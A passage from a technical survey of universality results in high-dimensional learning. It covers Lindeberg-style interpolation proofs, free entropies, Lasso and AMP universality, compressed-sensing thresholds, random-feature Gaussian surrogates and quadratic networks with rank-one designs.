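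−sin(t)cos(t) C + sin(t)cos(t) C = 0.

This step uses the matching second moments. If Φ and G had different covariances C_Φ and C_G, the cross-covariance would be sin(t)cos(t)(C_G − C_Φ), and the covariance would change along the path.

If Φ were Gaussian, U and Ũ would be jointly Gaussian, and zero correlation would make them independent. For a non-Gaussian Φ they can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Let z = Tr[U S] and z̃ = Tr[Ũ S] for a fixed S. Expanding the product, and using that G is independent of Φ and symmetric, gives

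E[z² z̃] = −cos²(t) sin(t) E[(Tr[ΦS])³].

For the rank-one design, the third moment on the right is 8 Σ λ_i³/d^{3/2}. At t = π/4 and S = I, E[z² z̃] is −0.28 when d = 100 and tends to zero as d grows. If S instead has a single nonzero eigenvalue √d, it is −2.83 at every d. The remaining steps show that all such dependence between U and Ũ disappears in the limit when S is restricted to directions with nearly Gaussian projections.

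Let F(t) be the function F with every Φ_μ replaced by U_μ(t). To keep the formulas short, suppose for now that the loss on sample μ has the form ℓ(Tr[U_μ S]), so that the design enters through this projection alone. The chain rule gives

dF/dt = −(1/d²) Σ_μ ⟨ Tr[Ũ_μ S] ℓ′(Tr[U_μ S]) ⟩,

where ⟨·⟩ is the average over the posterior distribution at time t, using all the samples. The n samples have the same law, so every term has the same mean and

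d/dt E F = −(n/d²) E ⟨ Tr[Ũ_1 S] ℓ′(Tr[U_1 S]) ⟩.

Since n/d² tends to α, the task comes down to showing that this single expectation tends to zero.

In the real model, the label y_μ also depends on the design through Tr[U_μ S*], so the chain rule produces a second term containing Tr[Ũ_μ S*]. The signal S* does not depend on the sensing matrices, so the same argument covers this term as long as S* is also in the set of allowed directions.

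### Taking one sample out

The posterior average ⟨·⟩ depends on U_1, which is the difficulty that fitted directions always bring. Bayes' rule separates the dependence exactly. For any function A of S,

⟨A(S)⟩ = ⟨A(S) e^{−ℓ(Tr[U_1 S])}⟩_1 / ⟨e^{−ℓ(Tr[U_1 S])}⟩_1.

The average ⟨·⟩_1 leaves out sample 1, and the samples are independent, so ⟨·⟩_1 is independent of Φ_1 and G_1. In the numerator, we can therefore hold S fixed and average over sample 1 first. This does not finish the proof, because the denominator contains the projections of U_1 on all candidates S at once, and the CLT condition controls only one projection at a time.

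The published proofs compare the whole law of F, not just its mean, by tracking E ψ(F) for smooth test functions ψ. The derivative therefore carries an extra factor ψ′(F), which also depends on sample 1. Removing the sample changes F, and hence this factor, by order 1/d², and the resulting error vanishes.

Saeed and Montanari deal with the denominator by a polynomial approximation, which they regard as the main innovation of the proof. Call the denominator D. With a non-negative loss it lies between 0 and 1, and

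1/D = Σ_{j=0}^{J} (1 − D)^j + (1 − D)^{J+1}/D.

If the loss never exceeds B, then D ≥ e^{−B}, and the last term is at most e^{B}(1 − e^{−B})^{J+1}. For B = 1 and J = 10, this is below 0.02. The degree J depends on B and the accuracy required, but not on d.

An unbounded loss could make D very small. The tail assumption matters here, as it does elsewhere in the proof, because it makes large projections, and therefore large losses, rare enough for the approximation to hold on average. Xu and colleagues first assume that the output function φ and its first two derivatives are bounded, which bounds the loss for given noise. They remove this restriction at the end by approximating a general φ.

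A power of an average is an average over independent copies. So

D^j = ⟨ exp(−ℓ(Tr[U_1 S_1]) − … − ℓ(Tr[U_1 S_j])) ⟩_1,

where S_1, …, S_j are independent draws from the posterior without sample 1, called replicas in statistical physics. After expanding the polynomial, one only has to control the terms

E[ Tr[Ũ S_0] ℓ′(Tr[U S_0]) exp(−Σ_{l=0}^{j} ℓ(Tr[U S_l])) ],  j ≤ J,

uniformly over S_0, …, S_j in the set of allowed directions. The subscript 1 has gone because only one sample remains, and none of the S_l depends on it. Each term involves at most J + 1 projections of Φ and as many of G.

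### Finitely many projections

The CLT condition covers a single projection, but these terms depend on the joint law of several. Since B_op(M) is symmetric and convex, the condition extends to any fixed number of projections, as it does for design vectors. The number of projections here stays fixed as d grows because the degree J does not depend on d.

The CLT condition only covers bounded functions, but the factor Tr[Ũ S_0] in the terms above is unbounded. The covariance of the design determines this factor's variance, which is (2/d) Tr[S_0²] ≤ 2M². Values beyond a cut-off K therefore contribute at most 2M²/K times the bound on ℓ′, which is as small as necessary for large enough K.

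Now replace Φ with a GOE matrix G̃ that is independent of G. In place of U and Ũ the terms contain

V = cos(t) G̃ + sin(t) G and Ṽ = −sin(t) G̃ + cos(t) G.

These are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so they are independent. Everything in the term except Tr[Ṽ S_0] is a function of V, so the expectation factorises, and one factor is E Tr[Ṽ S_0] = 0. The Gaussian term is therefore zero at every d. The difference between the original term and the Gaussian term tends to zero, so the original term also tends to zero.

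The derivative of E F therefore tends to zero at every t. Since it is also bounded uniformly in t and d, integrating over the path shows that E F(0) − E F(π/2) tends to zero. For the free entropy of matrix sensing, Xu and colleagues first prove this for priors whose matrices have all their eigenvalues in a fixed interval [−M, M], so that every posterior draw lies in B_op(M). They then use a second interpolation, between the original prior and a truncated one, to extend the result to priors without a strict bound.

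### From free entropies to the lowest training loss

Empirical risk minimisation looks for the lowest point of a function, with no posterior distribution in sight. One can still write the minimum as a limit of free entropies. Take a finite grid 𝒩 of candidates with spacing ε, let R̂(θ) be the training loss with its penalty, and define, for β > 0,

f(β) = −(1/(nβ)) log Σ_{θ∈𝒩} exp(−nβ R̂(θ)).

The sum is at least its largest term and at most |𝒩| times that term. Therefore

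min over 𝒩 of R̂ − log|𝒩|/(nβ) ≤ f(β) ≤ min over 𝒩 of R̂.

A ball of radius R in p dimensions can be covered to within distance ε by at most (1 + 2R/ε)^p grid points, so the gap is at most (p/n) log(1 + 2R/ε)/β. With p = n, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 3.04/β, or 0.03 at β = 100. Physicists call β an inverse temperature and the limit of large β the zero-temperature limit.

The interpolation argument applies to f(β) for any fixed β and ε, with βℓ in place of ℓ and the grid in place of the prior. The proof lets n tend to infinity first, then refines the grid and raises β. The order matters because, with a loss bounded by 1, the approximation of 1/D has to hold down to D = e^{−β}, which requires a power series of degree roughly βe^β. That degree is about 220,000 for β = 10 and more than 10^45 for β = 100. It does not depend on n, so the limit theorem holds, but the argument gives no useful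 error bound at realistic sample sizes.

Replacing the full set of candidates with a grid is harmless only if the training loss cannot change much within one grid cell. Saeed and Montanari derive this from subgaussian tails. Projections of the rank-one design have heavier, exponential tails, and Bandeira and Maillard could not control the change in the loss per unit of Frobenius norm. They bound it per unit of operator norm instead. For a loss with slope at most L, the change is at most L times

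max over ‖R‖_op ≤ 1 of (1/d²) Σ_μ |Tr[Φ_μ R]|.

Choosing the worst R separately for each sample would give a bound that grows like √d, since the absolute eigenvalues of one Φ_μ sum to about 2√d. But a single R cannot be the worst for most samples at once, and Bandeira and Maillard show that the maximum over R stays bounded except with probability of order e^{−n}. Their universality result for the minimum therefore covers closed sets of matrices inside a fixed operator-norm ball, and it also requires a bounded loss with a bounded derivative.

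### Why convexity is no longer necessary

According to Saeed and Montanari, Hu and Lu gave the first proof for designs with dependent entries. Hu and Lu swap the rows one by one and bound the change in the minimum by bounding how far the minimiser moves. One loss term contributes a gradient of length about √p/n, which is of order 1/√n. Because the objective is strongly convex, this gradient moves the minimiser by a distance of the same order.

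Without convexity, changing one sample can make the minimiser jump. Suppose the objective averages losses between 0 and 1 over 1,000 samples and has two distant local minima, with values 0.5000 and 0.5001. Changing one sample can raise the first value by as much as 0.001. If the second value does not change, the minimiser jumps to the second local minimum, while the global minimum value rises by only 0.0001. A proof that tracks the minimiser fails here, even though the minimum value is stable.

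The free entropy f(β) is a smooth function of the data, and its derivative is an average over all candidates, each weighted by exp(−nβ R̂). Candidates in both valleys contribute, and the calculation never uses the minimiser.

Saeed and Montanari state the outcome as their Theorem 1. The unknown is a p×k matrix Θ with a fixed number k of columns θ_1, …, θ_k, and the quantity of interest is

R̂*(X) = min over Θ of { (1/n) Σ ℓ(Θᵀx_i, ε_i) + r(Θ) },

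where the rows x_i of X are independent with a common law and the ε_i are noise variables. The theorem assumes the following.

- The ratio p/n stays between two positive constants.
- Each column θ_j ranges over a compact set 𝒞_j inside a ball of fixed radius.
- The penalty r is locally Lipschitz in the Frobenius norm, with constants that do not depend on p.
- For directions in 𝒞_j of at most unit length, the projections of x are subgaussian with a uniform constant. The surrogate has a bounded mean and bounded variance along the same directions.
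- The loss ℓ is non-negative and either Lipschitz, or locally Lipschitz with polynomial upper and lower bounds on its growth.
- The noise variables are independent of the design and of one another, and uniformly subgaussian.
- Every 𝒞_j lies inside a domain of Gaussianity for x.

Under these assumptions, for every bounded Lipschitz function ψ,

E ψ(R̂*(X)) − E ψ(R̂*(G)) → 0,

where the rows of G are independent Gaussian surrogates. In particular, R̂*(X) converges in probability to a constant ρ if and only if R̂*(G) does. The loss, the penalty and the sets 𝒞_j need not be convex.

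Labels fit into the theorem by a small trick. If y_i depends on θ*ᵀx_i and noise, one adds θ* to Θ as an extra column and lets its constraint set contain the single point θ*. The loss then has one more argument, and nothing else changes. (Binary labels drawn at random need a separate smoothness condition on their probabilities.)

The theorem requires 𝒞_j to lie inside the domain of Gaussianity, a restriction practitioners rarely impose. When the search set is larger, the theorem still applies to the part inside the domain. Restricting a search cannot lower the minimum, so the Gaussian value on this part is an asymptotic upper bound for the unrestricted minimum under the real design. Equality requires showing that no candidate outside the domain does noticeably better.

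### From minimum values to errors

One can recover the test error from minimum values by tilting the objective. Let R^g(θ) be the test error of θ on a fresh Gaussian sample, and for a small number s let

R̂_s(θ) = R̂(θ) + s R^g(θ),

with minimum R̂*_s. No analyst could run this procedure, since R^g is unknown; it is only a device in the proof. The added term does not depend on the training samples, so one can treat it as part of the penalty, and the theorem shows that R̂*_s is universal for every fixed s.

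Let θ̂ be a minimiser of the original objective. Inserting θ̂ into the tilted objective can only overestimate its minimum, so R̂*_s ≤ R̂*_0 + s R^g(θ̂), and likewise with −s. Rearranging gives, for s > 0,

(R̂*_s − R̂*_0)/s ≤ R^g(θ̂) ≤ (R̂*_0 − R̂*_{−s})/s.

The upper and lower bounds have the same limits under the two designs. If R̂*_s converges to a function ρ(s) that is differentiable at s = 0, then letting s → 0 in the bounds shows that R^g(θ̂) converges to ρ′(0) under both designs. Because θ̂ lies in the domain of Gaussianity, its error on a fresh real sample has the same limit as R^g(θ̂).

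The argument can fail when ρ is not differentiable at zero. Suppose the Gaussian problem has two groups of near-minimisers, both with limiting training loss 0.3, but with test errors 0.4 and 0.6. For small s, the tilted minimum tends to 0.3 + 0.4s when s is positive and to 0.3 + 0.6s when s is negative. The function ρ then has a kink at zero, and the squeeze shows only that the test error lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Which group contains the minimiser depends on differences in training loss that vanish as n grows, and universality does not control differences that small.

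Saeed and Montanari give three conditions, any one of which excludes this. The first is that ρ is differentiable at zero. The second is that every θ whose Gaussian test error differs from the limiting value by a fixed amount has a training loss above the minimum by a fixed amount. The third is that the loss is convex, the penalty is strongly convex, and the search set is convex. Strong convexity then keeps the minimisers of R̂_s and R̂_{−s} within a distance of order s of each other, so the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant times s. The first two conditions are on the Gaussian problem, so they can be checked with methods such as the Gaussian comparison inequalities.

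For models that can fit the training data perfectly, the proof reverses the weights and minimises s R̂(θ) + R^g(θ) with s large, which penalises any departure from a perfect fit. Let ρ_test(τ) be the limit of the smallest Gaussian test error among candidates with training loss at most τ. If ρ_test is continuous at τ = 0, the smallest test error over near-perfect fits is universal. The argument needs continuity because universality does not separate a training loss of exactly zero from one that tends to zero.

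The Bayesian version of the tilt is side information, the extra weak observation that links the free entropy to the MMSE. Xu and colleagues choose an even tensor power of S*, seen through Gaussian noise. Take the second power S*⊗S*, whose entries are the products S*_ij S*_kl, and write

Y′ = √λ S*⊗S* + Z′,

with independent standard Gaussian noise Z′ and strength λ. An even power is blind to the sign of S*, which a channel may hide. The side information does not involve the design. In the interpolation it only changes the weight of each candidate S, so for every λ the free entropy, and with it the mutual information I(λ) between the signal and all the data, has the same limit under the real design and the GOE.

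A standard identity of information theory, the I-MMSE relation, states that

(1/d²) dI/dλ = ½ · (1/d²) E‖S*⊗S* − E[S⊗S | all data]‖².

The mutual information is concave in λ, and when concave functions converge, their derivatives also converge at every interior point where the limit is differentiable. This determines the limiting error for small positive λ. At λ = 0, concavity gives only a lower bound on the limiting error. For the rest, Xu and colleagues follow an existing proof for vector signals with independent entries.

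In the resulting theorem, the free entropy converges to the maximum of an explicit function of the overlap q. When the maximiser q* is unique, the absolute overlap |Tr[S S*]|/d between a posterior draw S and the signal S* converges to q*, and the mean-squared error on S*⊗S* converges to ρ² − q*², where ρ is the signal energy. If the prior only allows positive semidefinite matrices, the overlap cannot be negative, and the error on S* itself converges to ρ − q*.

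Uniqueness of q plays the same role here as differentiability does for the test error. If two values of q tie, an arbitrarily small amount of side information favours the larger one, and the derivative at λ = 0 no longer identifies the overlap without side information. The theorem therefore excludes the sampling ratios α at which a tie occurs. There are only countably many, because each tie produces a kink in the limiting mutual information, which is concave in α and so has at most countably many kinks. The theorem also requires the channel to be informative, meaning that P_out(y | z) varies with z for some output y.

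## Generalised linear models with independent entries or random features

For particular vector designs, stronger results hold than the general theorem on empirical risk minimisation. A few finite moments can replace its tail assumption, and many estimators stay among the allowed directions without being constrained to them. Least squares is the easiest case because one can compute its limit by hand.

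### Least squares with twice as many samples as unknowns

Let y = Xθ* + ε, where the n×p matrix X has i.i.d. entries with mean zero and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and n > p. The least-squares fit satisfies

θ̂ − θ* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

A fresh sample has identity covariance, so the excess test error (the part above the noise variance) is ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². Averaged over the noise, it equals

e = Tr (XᵀX)⁻¹ = (p/n) · (1/p) Σ_j 1/λ_j,

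where the λ_j are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance XᵀX/n. When p/n tends to γ < 1, these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is the same for every entry distribution with variance 1. It fills the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², and its Stieltjes transform m(z), the average of 1/(λ − z), solves

γ z m² − (1 − γ − z) m + 1 = 0.

Setting z = 0 gives m(0) = 1/(1 − γ), which is the average of 1/λ. Hence the excess error e tends to γ/(1 − γ), which equals 1 when n = 2p.

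The law describes only the bulk of the eigenvalues, so a single eigenvalue near zero could still dominate the sum of reciprocals. A finite fourth moment of the entries prevents this, because the smallest eigenvalue then tends to (1 − √γ)², about 0.086 when n = 2p. For a Gaussian design, the mean of e is exactly p/(n − p − 1), or 1.01 at n = 200 and p = 100. For random signs, the mean is infinite at every finite size because two columns of X coincide with a tiny positive probability, so the limit must be taken in probability rather than in mean.

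A second derivation shows where the distribution of the entries drops out. Let M_i be the matrix XᵀX without the contribution of row i, and let q_i = x_iᵀM_i⁻¹x_i. The leverage of sample i is h_i = q_i/(1 + q_i), and the n leverages add up to p. Since x_i is independent of M_i, the mean of q_i given M_i is Tr M_i⁻¹, which is close to e, and its variance is

2 Tr M_i⁻² + (E[x⁴] − 3) Σ_j ((M_i⁻¹)_jj)².

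Each sum has order 1/n, so every leverage is close to e/(1 + e). The leverages average p/n, which again gives e = γ/(1 − γ). The shape of the entry distribution appears only through the fourth moment, in a term that vanishes. The variance formula requires the coordinates to be independent, not just uncorrelated.

The signal θ* cancels from the error of least squares, so its coordinates can be any size, whereas large coordinates matter when there is a penalty or a nonlinear channel.

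### How many moments, and how large a coordinate

Korada and Montanari (2010), in *Applications of Lindeberg Principle in Communications and Statistical Learning*, proved an early universality result for the Lasso. They assumed a design with i.i.d. entries of variance 1/n and finite sixth moment, Gaussian noise and a signal with bounded coordinates, and they minimised the Lasso objective over a box that bounds every coordinate of the candidate. A typical coordinate has order one at this scaling, so the box prevents any one coordinate from making up a fixed share of the candidate's squared length. The average minimum of the objective then has the same limit for all such designs.

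The same paper proves a Bayesian result for code-division communication. Each of p users sends one symbol, +1 or −1, spread over n time slots ("chips") by a random sequence, and the receiver sees the sum plus Gaussian noise. The capacity per user is the mutual information between the symbols and the received signal, so it is a free entropy up to known terms. Its limit is the same for all i.i.d. sequences with a finite sixth moment. An explicit formula had been proved earlier for sparse sequences, and this universality extends it to dense ones up to about 1.49 users per chip. The box constraint holds automatically here because every symbol has size 1.

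Universality of the minimum cost does not by itself imply universality of the estimation error. Panahi and Hassibi (2017), in *A Universal Analysis of Large-Scale Regularized Least Squares Solutions*, proved that the average squared error of the Lasso is universal for subgaussian entries. According to Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, Panahi and Hassibi's result on the distribution of the estimated coefficients needed entries with vanishing third and fifth moments, which is close to requiring symmetry.

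Han and Shen removed both the symmetry assumption and the box constraint. Their general theorem requires a finite sixth moment for squared loss and a finite third moment for losses with bounded slope, such as absolute loss. It also requires a bound on the largest coordinate of the estimation error θ̂ − θ*, which they prove for three estimators. To bound coordinate j, they refit the model without column j of the design. The refitted vector is independent of that column, and its distance from the full fit is nearly of order one, while the error vector has length about √p. For the Lasso, no coordinate of the error exceeds a constant times √(log p), except with probability of order p^(−100). Rescaled to unit length, the error vector has no coordinate much above √(log p / p), which is about 0.03 at p = 10,000.

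For ridge regression and the Lasso, Han and Shen assume subgaussian entries and noise, mainly for simplicity. The Lasso penalty λ must also exceed a threshold when there are fewer samples than unknowns. For robust regression with a ridge penalty, they assume that the entries have a finite moment of order slightly above six, but they need no moment assumption on the noise, so it can be arbitrarily heavy-tailed.

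What carries over for the Lasso includes the distributions of the errors and residuals and the fraction of nonzero coefficients, and this gives confidence intervals. With the design scaled to entries of variance 1/n, and with k̂ nonzero coefficients in the Lasso fit, the debiased estimate and its standard error are

θ̂ᵈ = θ̂ + Xᵀ(y − Xθ̂)/(1 − k̂/n),  m̂ = √n ‖y − Xθ̂‖/(n − k̂).

The intervals θ̂ᵈ_j ± 1.96 m̂ then cover about 95% of the true coefficients, without any Gaussian assumption on the design. This coverage is an average over the coordinates, and Han and Shen left open whether it holds for a single chosen coordinate. Their probability bound contains the factor ε^(−24) for a coverage error of ε, so it supports the limit but is too weak to be useful for a data set of ordinary size.

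For subgaussian entries, the general theorem of Saeed and Montanari also covers correlated designs and binary labels with P(y = 1 | x) = g(θ*ᵀx) for a smooth g, as in logistic regression. They show when its constraint on the size of the candidates' coordinates is unnecessary. If p exceeds n by a fixed proportion, there is no penalty, and some minimiser has bounded length, then every vector with the same n fitted projections is also a minimiser. For any a < 1/8, at least one of these has a largest coordinate of order at most p^(−a). For separable penalties, they compare the Gaussian problem with a hybrid in which a vanishing fraction of the coordinates keep their real distribution and may take large coefficients. If the hybrid does not have a lower minimum, universality holds without the constraint.

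The weakest moment condition is for approximate message passing (AMP). In *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition*, Dwivedi and Kim (2026) prove that state evolution predicts the AMP iterates, after any fixed number of steps, for i.i.d. entries with a finite fourth moment. Earlier theorems assumed subgaussian entries or conditions on moments of all orders. A finite fourth moment is a natural condition because it keeps the largest of the np scaled entries x_ij/√n from staying at order one. Dwivedi and Kim truncate the entries at a fixed level, show that this changes the matrix little in operator norm, and replace the truncated entries with Gaussian ones.

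The classical proof for Gaussian matrices doesn't extend to non-Gaussian ones. It conditions on the past iterates and uses the independence of the explored and unexplored parts of the matrix. Dwivedi and Kim show that, among matrices with independent entries of equal variance, only Gaussian ones have this independence for every pair of directions, and that an earlier attempt at a similar theorem mistakenly relied on it. Their own theorem requires continuously differentiable update functions, which excludes the Lasso's soft-thresholding function because it has kinks. The subgaussian theorems remain the reference for that case.

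### Recovery thresholds in compressed sensing

In noiseless compressed sensing, one observes y = Xθ*, with n measurements of p > n unknowns, and a fraction s of the coordinates of θ* are nonzero. The ℓ1 method returns the vector with the smallest Σ|θ_j| that fits the data. In the high-dimensional limit, it recovers θ* when n/p is above a threshold that depends on s, called the Donoho–Tanner line, and fails below it.

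State evolution gives this line in a few steps. AMP with soft thresholding sees each coefficient through Gaussian noise of standard deviation m and shrinks it by τm. When m is small, a nonzero coefficient is far above the threshold, and its mean-squared error is m²(1 + τ²), from the noise and the shrinkage. A zero coefficient has error m² E[η(ζ; τ)²], with ζ standard Gaussian. One step therefore multiplies m² by (p/n) K(τ), where

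K(τ) = s(1 + τ²) + (1 − s) E[η(ζ; τ)²].

The error shrinks to zero if n/p exceeds the minimum of K over τ. For s = 0.25 the minimum is 0.583, attained near τ = 0.76, so recovering 250 nonzero coefficients among 1,000 takes about 583 measurements. State evolution is the same for all i.i.d. entries with enough moments, so the threshold is also the same.

*On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation with Respect to the Measurement Matrix* (Abbara, Baker and colleagues, 2019) considers, alongside the ℓ1 threshold, the Bayes-optimal error and the threshold of AMP when it uses the true distribution of the signal. This AMP threshold is always at least as good as the ℓ1 threshold. The limiting formula for the Bayes-optimal error is also the same for all i.i.d. entries with mean zero and unit variance.

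Without noise, the universality extends to matrices whose spectrum is far from the Marchenko–Pastur law. If X = UDVᵀ, where V is a uniformly random rotation independent of U and of the singular values in D, then multiplying y by Uᵀ and dividing by the nonzero singular values leaves a linear system that involves only rows of Vᵀ. Every such matrix therefore gives the same recovery problem as a Gaussian one. With noise, the division amplifies some noise components more than others, so the error depends on the spectrum.

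Abbara and colleagues also tested matrices that this argument does not cover. They ran vector AMP, a variant designed for general spectra, on a 50 by 50 grid of sparsity and sampling ratio, averaging 20 to 50 runs per point. The matrices were randomly chosen rows of a discrete cosine transform, Hadamard matrices (orthogonal rows of ±1) and random features f(WZ), with W and Z Gaussian and f either ReLU, tanh or the sign function. For ℓ1 recovery, with 2,000 to 4,096 unknowns, all the observed transitions fell on the Gaussian line. For Bayes-optimal recovery, a cosine transform with 1,000 unknowns matched the Gaussian prediction up to finite-size effects. The agreement was judged visually at moderate sizes, but it held across very different constructions.

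Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022), in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, have since proved part of this for structured matrices, in least squares with a convex penalty and Gaussian noise. They compare matrices with the same spectrum and sufficiently generic singular vectors, and require strong convexity to extend the result from an algorithm's iterates to the estimator.

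### Random ReLU features as a linear part plus noise

In the random features model, the design vector is the output of one neural network layer with untrained random weights. Let z be a standard Gaussian input in d dimensions and w_1, …, w_p random unit vectors. The features are x_j = σ(w_jᵀz), where σ is the activation function, and the analyst fits a linear or generalised linear model to them. The p features are dependent because they are all functions of the same d numbers.

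Each u_j = w_jᵀz is standard Gaussian. One can split σ(u) into a constant, a linear term and a remainder that is uncorrelated with both:

σ(u) = b_0 + b_1 u + f(u),  b_0 = E[σ(u)],  b_1 = E[u σ(u)],  b_*² = E[σ(u)²] − b_0² − b_1².

For the ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0), these numbers are

b_0 = 1/√(2π) = 0.399,

b_1 = 1/2,

b_*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 = 0.0908, so b_* = 0.301.

The Gaussian surrogate, which Loureiro gives for a general activation, is therefore

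g_j = 0.399 + 0.5 w_jᵀz + 0.301 ξ_j,

with ξ_1, …, ξ_p independent standard Gaussians that are also independent of z. About 73% of the variance of a ReLU feature is linear in the input and 27% becomes noise.

The remainder f(u_j) is a deterministic function of z, but it is uncorrelated with every linear function of z. The inputs of two different features have correlation r = w_jᵀw_k, which is of order 1/√d. The covariance of their linear parts is r/4, and the covariance of their remainders is about 0.08r². At r = 0.1, a typical value for d = 100, these are 0.025 and 0.0008. A weighted sum Σ θ_j f(u_j) with no dominant weight therefore has many almost uncorrelated terms, and it behaves like Gaussian noise independent of the linear part. If θ puts all its weight on one feature, the projection is the ReLU output itself, which is zero half of the time, so it is not Gaussian.

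The 0.08r² terms in the small covariances are all positive and average 0.08/d, so together they add about 0.08p/d to the second moment along the all-ones direction. The surrogate formula drops this correction, which is small next to the 0.159p that the constant 0.399 already contributes there.

The surrogate shows what such a network can learn. With n and p proportional to d, ridge regression on the features can recover only the linear component of the target function, and the rest of the target acts as extra label noise. The noise in the features also acts as a penalty. Suppose p is much larger than n, and the analyst fits the data exactly with the shortest coefficient vector. Averaging products of features over the random weights gives a kernel matrix close to

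0.159 · 11ᵀ + 0.25 ZZᵀ/d + 0.091 I,

where the rows of Z are the inputs and 1 is the all-ones vector. Dividing by 0.25 shows that the fit predicts like linear ridge regression on z, with an intercept and a penalty of 0.363 d‖β‖². The number 0.363 is 1 − 2/π, and the analyst never chose it.

These results apply when the number of samples is proportional to d. With on the order of d² samples, quadratic components become learnable and the features need a different surrogate.

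### Theorems for network features

According to Loureiro, El Karoui showed in 2010 that certain random kernel matrices have the spectrum of a shifted linear kernel, a precursor of the surrogate, and Mei and Montanari later proved the equivalence for ridge regression on random features. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) proved that training and test errors agree with those of the surrogate for strongly convex problems. In *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization*, Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2022) treated separable strongly convex penalties and the ℓ1 penalty.

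Saeed and Montanari apply their general theorem to random features using a central limit theorem from Hu and Lu. It shows that coefficient vectors of bounded length, with no coordinate above a constant times p^(−a) for some fixed a > 0, form a domain of Gaussianity. The activation must have three bounded derivatives and mean zero under a Gaussian input. The tanh function meets these conditions, but the ReLU does not, because it has a kink and a mean of 0.399, so their theorem is only a guide for the worked example. One can subtract the mean and smooth the kink over an arbitrarily small interval, but the theorem does not cover the limit in which the smoothing vanishes.

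One of their applications is a network with two hidden layers in which only the weights between those layers are trained, with logistic loss. The number of first-layer neurons exceeds the number of samples by a fixed proportion. If the second activation is bounded, Lipschitz and attains its maximum and minimum, as a clipped linear function does, then training without constraints on the weights is universal.

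*One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (2025) restates a related theorem by Ghane and colleagues for linear regression with more features than samples. Under technical conditions on the feature distribution, the solution that the training algorithm selects has the same limiting test error as it would under a Gaussian design with the same mean and covariance.

For neural tangent features, the products σ′(w_jᵀz) z, Saeed and Montanari proved the first universality theorem of this kind, even among convex losses. A network with m neurons has p = md such features, and they let m grow in proportion to d, so n is of order d². The coefficient matrix must lie in the domain of Gaussianity given by its operator norm. The activation must be four times differentiable, and for a standard Gaussian G it must satisfy

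E[σ′(G)] = 0 and E[G σ′(G)] = 0.

These conditions simplify the covariance of the features but are restrictive. An increasing activation such as tanh violates the first condition because its derivative is positive.

Their simulation suggests that the conclusion holds more widely. They drew 200 samples with clipped linear labels plus noise, computed random features or neural tangent features with tanh, and minimised a non-convex squared loss with a ridge penalty. As the number of features varied, the training and test errors, averaged over 100 repetitions, closely followed those for Gaussian data with the same covariance. Although they placed no constraint on the coefficients, the minimisers met the criteria for the domain of Gaussianity in both feature models.

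## Rank-one designs: quadratic networks and matrix sensing

Neural tangent features describe a network whose weights stay close to their starting values. A network with squared activations doesn't need this restriction, because its output is exactly linear in a matrix built from the weights, however far training moves them. The corresponding design vectors are the rank-one designs.

### A quadratic network as a linear model

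Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, let a "teacher" network with m hidden neurons label the data. Its weight vectors w_1, …, w_m are independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. For a standard Gaussian input x, the label is

y = (1/m) Σ_k (w_kᵀx/√d + √a z_k)²,

where the z_k are independent standard Gaussians and a sets the noise level. A student who knows this recipe, but not the weights, sees n examples and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

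Put the weight vectors in the columns of a d×m matrix W and let S* = WWᵀ/m. Expanding the square gives xᵀS*x/d plus terms that involve the z_k. Subtracting the average label 1 + a and multiplying by √d then gives

√d (y − 1 − a) ≈ Tr[ΦS*] + √Δ ε,  Δ = 2a(2 + a)/κ,

where Φ is the rank-one design built from x, κ = m/d, and ε is close to standard Gaussian. The cross terms w_kᵀx z_k contribute 4a/κ to the noise variance and the squares z_k² contribute 2a²/κ. One further term, √d (Tr S*/d − 1), is only of order 1/√m. With κ = 1/2 and √a = 0.25, the effective noise variance is about 0.52.

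The student loses nothing by estimating S* instead of W. Replacing W with WO, for any m×m rotation O, mixes the neurons but leaves S* and the distribution of the labels unchanged, so W and WO cannot be distinguished from the data.

The network has md = κd² weights, which suggests a sample size n = αd². According to Maillard and colleagues, earlier replica calculations by Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová showed that when n is only proportional to d, no method beats linear regression for networks this wide. With a squared activation, linear regression learns only the average label, because y is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x.

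### From a prediction to a theorem

Maillard and colleagues derived a closed formula for the student's smallest possible error, first by the replica method and then through a chain of three statements. They conjectured that replacing the rank-one matrices Φ with GOE matrices does not change the limiting free entropy. They also conjectured an expression for the free entropy of the GOE problem in terms of matrix denoising, in which one observes √r S* plus GOE noise. Finally, they proved an explicit formula for the free entropy of matrix denoising.

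Xu and colleagues proved both conjectures in 2025 under three assumptions. The first is that the prior of S* is rotationally invariant and has one of two forms. S* may have a density proportional to exp(−d Tr V(S)), where V″ is bounded below by a positive constant. Alternatively, S* may be positive semidefinite with rank m = κd < d and have a density of the same form in its nonzero eigenvalues, where V″(s) + (1 − κ)/s² is bounded below by a positive constant. Under either prior, the eigenvalues lie in a fixed interval except with exponentially small probability.

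The second assumption is that the design has the same covariance as the GOE and satisfies the one-dimensional CLT condition, as the rank-one design does. The third is that the channel has the form y = φ(Tr[ΦS*], a′) + √Δ ε, where Δ > 0 and a′ is an independent random input. Here φ must be continuous almost everywhere in its first argument, and its output must have a bounded moment of order slightly above two.

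The GOE prior has V(x) = x²/4. For the teacher network, S* is a Wishart matrix, with

V(x) = (κx − (κ − 1) log x)/2.

The curvature of V tends to zero as x grows, but a positive lower bound on a large bounded interval is enough because the eigenvalues stay bounded. At κ = 1, when the width equals d, the logarithm drops out and V(x) = x/2 has no curvature. The proof then lacks the Poincaré inequality for the prior needed to show that the free entropy concentrates. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude κ = 1, although they expect the result to hold there.

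### The limiting free entropy and error

Theorem 2.4 of Xu and colleagues states that the free entropy converges to

max over q ∈ [0, ρ] of min over r ≥ 0 of f(q, r),

f(q, r) = ψ(r) + α Ψ_out(q) + (r(ρ − q) + 1)/4,

where ρ is the signal energy.

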